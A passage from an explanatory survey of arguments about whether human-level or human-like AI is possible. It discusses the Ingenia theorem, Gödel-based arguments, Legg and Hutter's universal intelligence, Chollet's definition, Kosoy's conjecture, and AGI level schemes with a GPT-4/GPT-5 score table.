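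The advantage doesn't depend on the figure of 10%. The chance level is the average, over all behaviours, of the share of situations in which each behaviour is acceptable. So at least one stock reply beats chance, unless every behaviour is acceptable in the same share of situations. A hard instance of Perfect-vs-Chance has to be balanced in roughly this way. If one label were noticeably more common than the other, a program that always gave that label would beat chance, and the solver could immediately answer that a perfect program exists. Human behaviour isn't balanced like that, since people apologise far more often than they recite any particular line of poetry.

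With these figures, AI-by-Learning has a trivial solution for human behaviour, because a program that can only apologise would meet the theorem's low standard. That counts against the paper's claim that existing AI systems fail even this standard, and a low standard strengthens the theorem only if programs fail to meet it. The trivial solution also shows that "better than chance" can't serve as a definition of human-like.

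They could answer that the standard applies as situations become more complex, and that a stock reply would be acceptable less and less often. But the program would fail only if its share of acceptable answers shrank faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for every fixed power *d*. That seems doubtful, because people also say they don't know in complicated situations.

A better answer would be to judge longer stretches of behaviour. If a behaviour were a conversation with 20 replies, and the stock reply were acceptable 10% of the time, independently each time, the program would get through the conversation with probability 10⁻²⁰. In practice it would do even worse, because repeating the same apology soon stops being acceptable. If conversations grew longer as situations became more complex, this probability would become negligible in the theorem's sense. However, the definition would have to change, because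 it fixes the length of a behaviour. Alternatively, the definition could require a program to beat the best stock reply by some margin. Either change would bring the target closer to what people mean by human-like, but the proof would still need an arbitrary *D*.

### The authors' side

Van Rooij and colleagues demand that anyone who calls human-like AI inevitable produce a tractable procedure for building it. That demand is fair whether or not the theorem is about people. But the lack of a known procedure is not evidence of impossibility on the scale they claim. Nobody knew a provably fast way to recognise prime numbers without making random choices until researchers found one in 2002.

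The theorem can also be stated more cautiously. A summary of a talk by van Rooij on the Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024) describes learning a model of human cognition from examples as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This wording leaves open whether suitable assumptions would make learning feasible. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional neural networks, which researchers believe are particularly easy to train on natural images because their design suits the structure of those images. The paper's abstract omits this qualification and calls the creation of human-like or human-level systems "intrinsically computationally intractable".

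Pointing out that human behaviour belongs to the class of distributions the theorem covers would not answer the objection. If cognition is tractable, an efficient program could in principle generate samples of human behaviour, so the human distribution is polytime-sampleable. But that class also includes distributions that are easy to learn, such as images with brightness labels, so belonging to it doesn't make human behaviour hard to learn.

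Their most promising reply is that human behaviour has no fixed structure for a learner to exploit. The paper describes human intelligence as able to "incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems", and people can in principle carry out any computation with pen and paper. Guerzhoy doubts that people execute arbitrary algorithms. Even if they sometimes do, AI-by-Learning measures success over the whole distribution of situations, so common ones count for more than rare ones. If obscure pen-and-paper computations made up 1% of situations, a program could get all of them wrong and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy.

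## Other impossibility arguments and the idea of human ability each assumes

The Ingenia Theorem is one of many arguments that machines can't match people. Guerzhoy's 2026 taxonomy covers those aimed at language models and sorts them by the kind of limit they claim:

1. Human-level language is uncomputable, so no program could produce it, however long it ran.
2. A program could produce it, but only with an infeasible amount of computation.
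3. A feasible program exists, but a language model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data.
4. Language models can't represent such a program, whatever data they learn from.
5. Producing human language isn't a computation at all, so expecting a computer to do it is a category error.

Guerzhoy separates arguments that assert one of the first two limits from those that say only that it may exist, because an assertion needs a proof. For example, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, roughly, working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. The problem is intractable in general, but Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy counts his argument among those that say only that a limit may exist.

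Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments reduce to the third kind, the claim about learning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, has argued that human-level language requires a model of the world, which language models lack. Mathematical results suggest that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so Guerzhoy takes the question to be whether a network could learn a world model from text. His finding depends partly on his default assumption that sceptics who say language models lack some mechanism mean that the models can't learn it. Some sceptics may mean something stronger.

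Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort a wider range of theorems by mechanism, such as self-reference or a lack of data. Next to a theorem about the unpredictability of superhuman AI, they write "definition of superhuman?" Arguments about human ability need their definitions checked too. An argument that credits people with something no actual person can do may be correct about an ideal reasoner and still leave open whether a machine can match people.

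### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that human mathematical ability exceeds that of any computer. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a machine could derive theorems one after another. For any such system *F* that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* that in effect means "*F* does not prove this sentence". If *F* proved *G*, it would also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that *G* is false. So if *F* is consistent (it never proves a contradiction), it doesn't prove *G*, and *G* is true.

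Suppose some machine matches a mathematician's reasoning, and let *F* be the formal system that describes the machine. The mathematician can follow Gödel's argument and see that *G* is true, but *F* can't prove *G*, so the mathematician can do something the machine can't. The same reasoning applies to any other machine.

Guerzhoy puts this argument in the first category, though he thinks it often implies the fifth. Penrose suggests that human thought may be a kind of computation that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could perform.

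The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that *G* is true. Gödel's argument shows only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and a strong enough *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To go further than the machine, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. But *F* is supposed to describe the mathematician's own reasoning. According to Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, a core objection to the argument is that people can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

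Actual mathematicians don't meet the requirement. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from logical axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that the axioms led to a contradiction. Mathematicians would also need a complete description of their own reasoning to write down the right *G*, and nobody has one.

Gödel showed that no consistent formal system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so an idealised reasoner who is consistent, can prove their own consistency and knows their own full description can't be a machine. This leaves open whether a machine can match real mathematicians, who sometimes make mistakes. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but a fallible program can still assert *G*.

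### Panigrahy and Sharan on safe and trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan use a similar construction for a more modest claim. They don't argue that people can outdo every machine, only that people can outdo a machine that is both safe and trusted. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
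- A system is an *AGI* if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has some chance above zero of solving the problem too.

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. An earlier version of the paper used "safe" instead of "accurate" and "AGI" instead of "human-level reasoning". The new terms describe the result better.

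Their main example is the task of deciding whether a computer program always stops. They construct a program that queries the AI system, *A*, about whether this very program always stops. If *A* answers yes, the program runs forever, and if *A* gives any other answer, the program stops at once. Both yes and no would therefore be false answers, so a safe system has to answer "don't know", and the program stops.

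Anyone who trusts *A* can follow this reasoning and prove that the program stops. They have then solved a problem that *A* can't solve, so *A* isn't an AGI. This simple version assumes that *A* always gives an answer and doesn't use randomness, but the full proof drops both assumptions. Training a better system to handle the program doesn't help, because the same construction yields a new program that the better system can't handle.

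The result also holds for some finite problems, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. For any *T*, there is a network of size *T* for which a safe and trusted system needs almost *T* steps, but a person can settle the question with a proof whose length doesn't grow with *T*.

Whether a person meets this definition of AGI depends on their willingness to guess. A coin toss between yes and no has a 50% chance of being right about any program, which is enough to count as an AGI at this task, so a person who guesses whenever they are unsure also counts. A person who answers only when certain doesn't count, because other people can prove things that they can't. The definition compares a system with everyone at once, and Panigrahy and Sharan say readers may treat it as a definition of superintelligence if they prefer.

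The construction would also work against a person. Suppose Alice never makes a false claim about programs, and Bob trusts her. A program prompts Alice to say whether it always stops. It runs forever if she says yes, and stops if she says anything else or doesn't reply within an hour. Bob can prove that the program stops, but Alice can't say so without making it run forever. She may understand the situation and be a much better mathematician than Bob. She fails only because her answer changes what the program does. The AI system fails for the same reason, so its failure isn't evidence that it lacks some human ability.

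Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem shows that an infallible system that people knew to be infallible would have blind spots, at least about programs that consult it. They suggest that such programs may not be far-fetched once AI systems have general-purpose abilities. They don't claim that human reasoning is superior, and they acknowledge that the infallible system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. People make false claims, so a machine could match them without being infallible, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a machine.

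They also prove a version that allows some error. The probability with which the system answers "halts" must be within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. For any such system that always finishes its work, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it. The accuracy requirement is still far stricter than ordinary calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance, whereas this system has to be close for every program. A program that doesn't use randomness either halts or doesn't, so a system that answers "halts" half the time for even one such program fails the requirement. No person is that reliable about every program they are willing to judge.

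### Landgrebe and Smith on modelling the brain

The obstacle could also lie in the brain itself. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book from 2023, argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can model the brain mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in a revised second edition. They define AGI as AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. Their argument has four steps:

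1. The only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system, so AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, which they distinguish from being beyond present technology or forbidden by the laws of physics. In their view, the behaviour of a complex system depends on more of its past than the last step or two, and averaging over time and space loses information about the system. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and say that modelling the brain would require a mathematical discovery even more far-reaching than calculus.

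Part of their case is that nobody can train a neural network to converse as people do, because representative samples of human dialogue are impossible to collect. This goes further than van Rooij and colleagues, who assume Dr. Ingenia has perfect samples and argue that learning is still infeasible. The argument about dialogue samples would belong to the third category in Guerzhoy's taxonomy.

In the most direct reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the philosopher and AI researcher William Rapaport argues that the book shows at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". To prove that AGI is mathematically impossible, they would have to show that no undiscovered type of model could work either. The comparison with calculus suggests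 that such a discovery is unlikely, but doesn't prove that it is impossible.

Rapaport also questions the need for emulation. Emulating a person requires a machine to follow the same internal procedure, while simulating one requires only that it produce the same results. He argues that many AI researchers, if not most, aim only for simulation. Landgrebe and Smith say they consider and reject ways of building an AGI without emulating human intelligence. Their argument depends heavily on that rejection, because the difficulty of modelling the brain wouldn't prevent anyone from building a machine that doesn't need such a model.

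The book's definition of AGI asks for no more than human competence, so people satisfy it. But the argument then demands something that people can't do. As Rapaport quotes them, Landgrebe and Smith hold that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that replaces people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport points out that human drivers aren't perfect, and that an important measure of a self-driving car is whether it leads to fewer serious accidents. Conversation doesn't require exact predictions either, since two old friends can talk for hours even though neither can predict the other's next sentence.

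If Landgrebe and Smith are right about complex systems, no machine will predict exactly what a particular person will do next. That would rule out a very strict kind of human-likeness, but people can't make such predictions either. A machine could still cope with the world as well as people do, which is all Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI requires.

### Majumdar on generality relative to a set of tasks

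In *The Relativity of AGI*, a January preprint, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" can't define AGI because people differ too much from one another and their competence depends on which tasks they face. He defines AGI without reference to people, as a relation between an agent *A* and four things: a set of tasks, a probability distribution μ for how often each task comes up, a performance score Π, and a budget *B* that limits resources such as computation, memory and time.

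The agent has to satisfy nine conditions. The first is breadth:

Pr[Π(τ, *A*; *B*) ≥ θ] ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn from μ.

With θ = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, for example, the agent must score at least 0.7 on tasks that make up at least 90% of the distribution. It must also adapt to new tasks, benefit from experience with earlier ones, combine skills and cope with small changes to a task. Finally, it must be able to pursue general goals, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success accurately and obey constraints.

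An agent can therefore be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. Suppose a woman handles 95% of the tasks she meets in her own country but only 60% in a country whose language she can't read. With δ = 0.1, she meets the breadth condition at home and fails it abroad. Majumdar concludes that a claim to have built an AGI has no definite meaning unless it specifies the tasks.

He also says that people don't satisfy any formal notion of generality, because their competence depends on the distribution of tasks. But his own definition asks only for competence relative to a distribution, so that dependence doesn't exclude people. Whether a particular person qualifies depends on the tasks and thresholds. Many people might fail the condition on self-assessment. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time when they feel 90% sure meets it only if the permitted error is at least 20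 percentage points.

The condition on tools requires that access to tools raise the agent's average score by at least a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 0.05 and the highest possible score is 1. A person who averages 0.6 without tools and 0.8 with them passes. A machine that averages 0.98 without tools fails, because it can't improve by 0.05. A machine could therefore outperform people at every task and still not count as an AGI.

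The preprint's proofs don't support its stronger claims. According to the abstract, "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution of tasks can make an agent lose its status as an AGI, but the theorem shows this only for changes larger than δ. If δ is 10% and an agent fails 4% of tasks, a change that shifts less than 6% of the probability can't push its failures above 10%. Another theorem, that no agent can be robust to every kind of change to a task, has a faulty proof. It treats any failure as a violation, although the robustness condition tolerates a certain proportion of failures.

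Majumdar also claims that AGI is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine from any agent's description whether it is an AGI. He infers that an agent can't reliably certify itself as one. His proof uses Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

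Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have limited resources. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and a deterministic agent has an hour for each. An examiner can run it on every task and calculate its scores in at most 1,000 hours. If there are infinitely many tasks, the examiner can test a random sample and estimate the failure rate as precisely as they like, which leaves real doubt only about agents very close to the threshold. The proof therefore doesn't establish undecidability for the agents the definition covers.

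Even a valid theorem of this kind would rule out only an algorithm that is right about every possible agent. Particular agents might still be verifiable, just as some satisfiability problems are easy although the general problem is hard. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify a self-modifying AGI as permanently safe, but accepts that an algorithm can check such a system at a single fixed moment. If human thought is a computation, a general undecidability theorem would also apply to people. An examiner's inability to certify every possible mind would then be no reason to think that machines can't do what people do.

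## Defining intelligence without reference to people

Majumdar's definition of AGI does not specify which tasks to include. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier tried to avoid choosing tasks by including every task a computer could set. Their measure depends only on performance, so it is relevant to whether a machine is human-level but not to whether it is human-like.

### Why leave people out

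In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale of intelligence for people, dogs, flies, robots and programs. IQ can't provide one, because it ranks a person against other people, with the average fixed at 100. Ranking machines against each other would not work well either, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and their average changes whenever the technology improves. Human tests also include tasks that show little about a machine, such as memorising digits and doing sums, which once seemed to be marks of intelligence but are trivial for a computer.

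The Turing test has a different problem. A machine passes if judges can't tell it from a person in typed conversation, so the test rewards faking typing errors and pretending to be slow at arithmetic. Legg and Hutter mention a person who failed because a judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

The human standard also changes over time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, points out that people with better education and tools can do more. A machine that matches people in one decade might not match people in a later one.

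### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing.

In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and gets a reward for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

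The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*.

The terms have the following meanings:

- π is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, described by the probabilities of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
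- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment.
- *K*(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed general-purpose computer, the *reference machine*.

The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that prefers the simpler rule will do better on average if simpler environments carry more weight.

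Specialized systems score poorly on this scale. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue can only play chess, which is just one environment. If describing chess takes at least 1,000 bits, perfect play adds less than 10⁻³⁰¹ to the score.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because that would require proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment, which means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever without producing a result, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are just slow. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score from a random sample of environments instead. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and noted that the measure is computable only in the limit.

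AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI isn't computable either, so no one can build it.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A game takes very few bits to describe in a programming language that has a built-in command for it, and many more in a language that doesn't.

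Suppose there are only two environments, with descriptions of 1 bit and 3 bits. Agent A gets the full reward of 1 in the first and nothing in the second, and agent B does the reverse. A's score is 2⁻¹ = 0.5 and B's is 2⁻³ = 0.125, so A is four times as intelligent by this measure. On a different reference machine, the first environment might take 3 bits to describe and the second 1 bit. A then scores 0.125 and B scores 0.5, although neither agent has changed.

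One general-purpose computer can imitate another by running a translation program, so switching machines lengthens any description by at most the length of that program. But even a short translation program can change the weights greatly. In the example, changing each description by two bits reversed the ranking. A change of 100 bits would alter a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can depend on the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as desired if the reference machine is chosen to suit it.

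The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent acts. With a suitable choice of reference machine, this environment has a very short description and therefore a very large weight. Any agent that acts is heavily penalised, so doing nothing is nearly optimal.

A similar construction can make AIXI score near zero. Suppose one environment has 99.9% of the total weight, and it gives the maximum reward forever after one first move and zero forever after another. An agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999, and one that makes the wrong move scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. The environment can be designed so that an AIXI built for a different reference machine makes the wrong move.

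The choice of reference machine matters less for prediction. A predictor that starts with bad assumptions can correct them by observing what happens, so changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. But an agent that wrongly expects disaster from an action will avoid it, and so may never discover the mistake. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective" unless there is a natural choice of reference machine.

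### Replies to the result

Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for a natural machine that a definition could use to exclude them. One possible criterion is that an acceptable machine and an ordinary one must be able to imitate each other with short translators. However, with a margin of 0.001, a machine that favours inaction can imitate the ordinary one with a translator of only 10 bits. The translator in the other direction can also be short, because the behaviour it has to describe, "do nothing", is easy to describe. The criterion also requires someone to decide which machine is ordinary, which is the original problem.

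The theorem shows that some machines give absurd rankings. It doesn't show that switching between common programming languages would change whether a person ranks as more intelligent than a particular AI system. But nobody can rule this out, because the scores can't be calculated.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a different measure, which compares the number of independent outputs a system can produce with the length of its description. The result depends on the domain of inputs and outputs, and the paper argues that it should, because intelligence is always relative to some domain.

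In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) uses a language model as the reference machine. In his test, AI systems must continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The rule, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", is short for a language model but would be very long for a bare computer, which has no geographical information. To measure a problem's difficulty, he finds a prompt that makes the reference model give the right continuation. He then adds the number of bits needed to encode the prompt, given the sequence so far, to the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes. If the best prompt takes 20 bits to encode and the model processes 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 20 + 10 = 30 bits.

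This measure can be estimated, unlike universal intelligence. Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models and found a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and performance. People influence the scale through the human writing that the reference model learned from, not by taking the test. He says this fixes the representations to human culture.

Genewein and colleagues treat universal intelligence as a continuum, with human-level AGI at some point along it, superintelligence further up and AIXI at the end. This lets them discuss progress without calculating any scores. However, they still refer to people to define where AGI begins, which they put at roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They also allow that the set of tasks could be restricted to those of "current and future human interest".

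The weighting is also open to objection. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects weighting those environments by simplicity. An average over all computable worlds may also reveal little about performance in this one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, and that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth would outperform it here.

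### Chollet's definition and human priors

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks a universal scale is the wrong goal. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill alone is not evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how efficiently a system turns its priors (the knowledge it starts with) and its experience into new skills. The measure applies to a particular range of tasks and accounts for how hard it is to generalise to them.

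Suppose two programs learn to play an unfamiliar board game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this definition. If the first program's developers had given it a book of winning openings, the comparison would have to allow for that.

Legg and Hutter's measure rewards fast learning but ignores how an agent came to perform well. They accept that an enormous table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Chollet would count the table as prior knowledge and would not take its performance as evidence of an ability to acquire skills.

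*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence. An experienced engineer may learn new skills more slowly than a student and still solve problems that the student can't.

Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but can't survive unaided on Venus, and nobody would call the human body universally capable. He thinks the mind is specialised in the same way. People are good at finding short routes between a few points on a map, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions, have more difficulty in three, and effectively can't solve them in four. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorems against universal intelligence, though Legg and Hutter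 argue that these don't apply to a measure that weights environments unequally.

Chollet concludes that a human frame of reference is "necessary", and it enters his proposal in two ways. The tasks must be ones that matter to people, since he thinks these are the only range of tasks that researchers can currently assess in a meaningful way. And a fair comparison requires the machine and the person to start with similar knowledge, so the test should assume only the priors that people are born with. He takes these from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge:

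- objects hold together, persist and interact by contact;
- some objects are agents that pursue goals;
- small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted;
- space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

Chollet argues that the test should not include anything people learn later, such as language, the meaning of an arrow or the concept of a cat. He adds that researchers shouldn't use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors. His definition is therefore hard to apply to language models, because someone has to decide how much of what the models learned from human text counts as prior knowledge and how much as experience.

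According to Hernández-Orallo, Chollet's formal definition is not used in practice in his puzzle benchmark, ARC, whose puzzles are mostly handmade and calibrated on human performance, and AI systems have already saturated several versions. A high score on ARC therefore shows skill at the puzzles. To measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, researchers would also need to know what knowledge the system started with and how much experience it used.

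### An unreachable optimum and a reachable threshold

AIXI is incomputable, so no machine can have the highest possible universal intelligence. This doesn't rule out a human-level machine, because people don't reach the maximum either. Suppose the maximum score is 0.9 and a typical person scores 0.3. A human-level machine needs only 0.3. People already achieve the human score, whatever it is, so if human thought is a form of computation, some program can too.

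In principle, a program could even score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter use a version of the measure in which rewards in the distant future count for very little. A program could store AIXI's choices for the first *k* steps in a table and behave arbitrarily afterwards. If *k* is large enough, its score is as close to AIXI's as desired.

Such a program exists, but people may not be able to find it. If ten observations are possible at each step, a table covering 30 steps needs about 10³⁰ entries, and nobody can compute the AIXI choices needed to fill it in. Genewein and colleagues describe other algorithms that approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for each further gain. How hard it is to reach the human score is a separate question from how hard it is to approach the optimum.

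Nobody knows what the human score is. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments but are unsure about more complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. They suggest that people may not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. A machine that can't hold a conversation could also exceed the human score by doing better in simple abstract games, and it would still fall short of what most people mean by human-level AI.

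### Kosoy's conjecture

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has suggested that finding highly intelligent programs may be intractable. Her forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* treats designing an AGI as the problem of finding a program that scores as high as possible on a measure like Legg and Hutter's. She conjectures that the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the program. Unlike the Ingenia Theorem, her conjecture is about creating intelligence from scratch, with no examples of human behaviour to learn from.

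Kosoy supports the conjecture with analogies but doesn't prove it. She compares an AGI to a "magic wand" that solves every problem delegated to it, and results in mathematics often rule out methods that powerful. She also points to a restricted form of AIXI's reasoning that considers only programs that finish within *T* steps. The obvious method takes time proportional to *T* × 2ᵀ, but under certain assumptions the reasoning would become tractable for a machine that could solve NP-complete problems instantly. This suggests a connection with NP-hardness, but doesn't show that designing an AGI is NP-hard.

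Evolution seems to be a counterexample, since it produced human intelligence with limited resources. Kosoy replies that this may have been extraordinary luck. In an infinite universe, even a very improbable event happens somewhere, and only places where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe it. Guerzhoy found it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept such luck.

If she is right, human existence is not evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. But luck would explain human intelligence equally well however hard the problem was, so it can't support the conjecture by itself. Kosoy looks for support in the timing of evolution. Lucky steps should be spread fairly evenly over the period when life is possible, but the last step to human intelligence seems to have come soon after earlier advances. She therefore proposes that intelligence has an easy part, which evolution could improve gradually,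 and a hard part, which appeared by chance. The post gives no independent evidence for this division, and a later note in it describes its treatment of this kind of reasoning as "unforgivably oversimplified".

The step from the best programs to adequate ones is a more serious problem. As in Dr. Ingenia's case, whether human-level intelligence is within reach depends not only on exponential growth but also on how long the shortest human-level program is and whether developers have a better method than testing every program. One commenter on the post objected that complexity theory is a bad analogy for reaching a fixed level of intelligence. Kosoy conceded to another commenter that the general problem may be exponentially hard while human-level intelligence is still feasible with available resources.

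Kosoy also says that the hard step, if there is one, must lie beyond the abilities of modern AI software. That software has improved a great deal since Kosoy wrote the post. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count as AGI. This leaves less room for the hard step but doesn't rule it out.

If creating an AGI from scratch is infeasible, Kosoy expects developers to reverse-engineer the human brain instead. Language models learn from what people have written, a route the post doesn't discuss. Even if her conjecture is true, that route might avoid the search from scratch, provided human writing contains enough information about the hard part and a feasible method can extract it.

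## Defining human level by the tests and jobs that people do

Nobody can calculate a person's universal intelligence, so nobody can use it to check whether a machine has reached the human score. A more practical approach is to give people and machines the same tasks and compare the results. Critics can then refute a claim that a system is human-level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Definitions of this kind require a machine to perform at a human level, but not to behave or think like a person.

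### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed the *Levels of AGI*, which rate a system by its performance and its generality. Apart from a level for tools that use no AI, there are five levels of performance:

- *Emerging* systems are as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- *Competent* systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
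- *Expert* systems reach at least the 90th percentile.
- *Virtuoso* systems reach at least the 99th percentile.
- *Superhuman* systems outperform everyone.

Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly limited task, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. Stockfish is superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals as Emerging AGI, because these systems were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most tasks. The researchers thought Competent AGI, which no public system had reached at the time, best matched what many earlier writers meant by AGI.

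The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Suppose 50 adults in 1,000 can translate from Polish. A system that translates better than 25 of them is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, although it outperforms 97.5% of all adults. This makes Competent AGI harder to reach than it may sound. Many people would qualify if the tasks were everyday ones, but probably no one would if they included translation, tax law and medical diagnosis, because people acquire few such skills.

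Morris and colleagues don't specify the tasks, and they decline to say what proportion a system must pass. They expect the proportion to be very high but below 100%, since people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. So the levels are a scheme for building a test, and two researchers who accept the scheme could still disagree about whether a system is a Competent AGI. The scheme also has no degrees between narrow and general, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into levels.

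### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed definition. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". It identifies these abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that many intelligence tests follow.

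CHC theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method applied to the scores of many people on many tests. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others, the method groups those tests as measures of a common ability. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

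Hendrycks and colleagues adapt this into ten domains worth ten points each, so the total is a percentage. Each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) are worth two points each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, so it scores seven out of ten.

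| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Most people can easily do the tasks in that domain, such as describing the main conflict in a film they saw last weekend. The latest model the paper scores is GPT-5, from 2025, so the 57% score does not cover the models of 2026.

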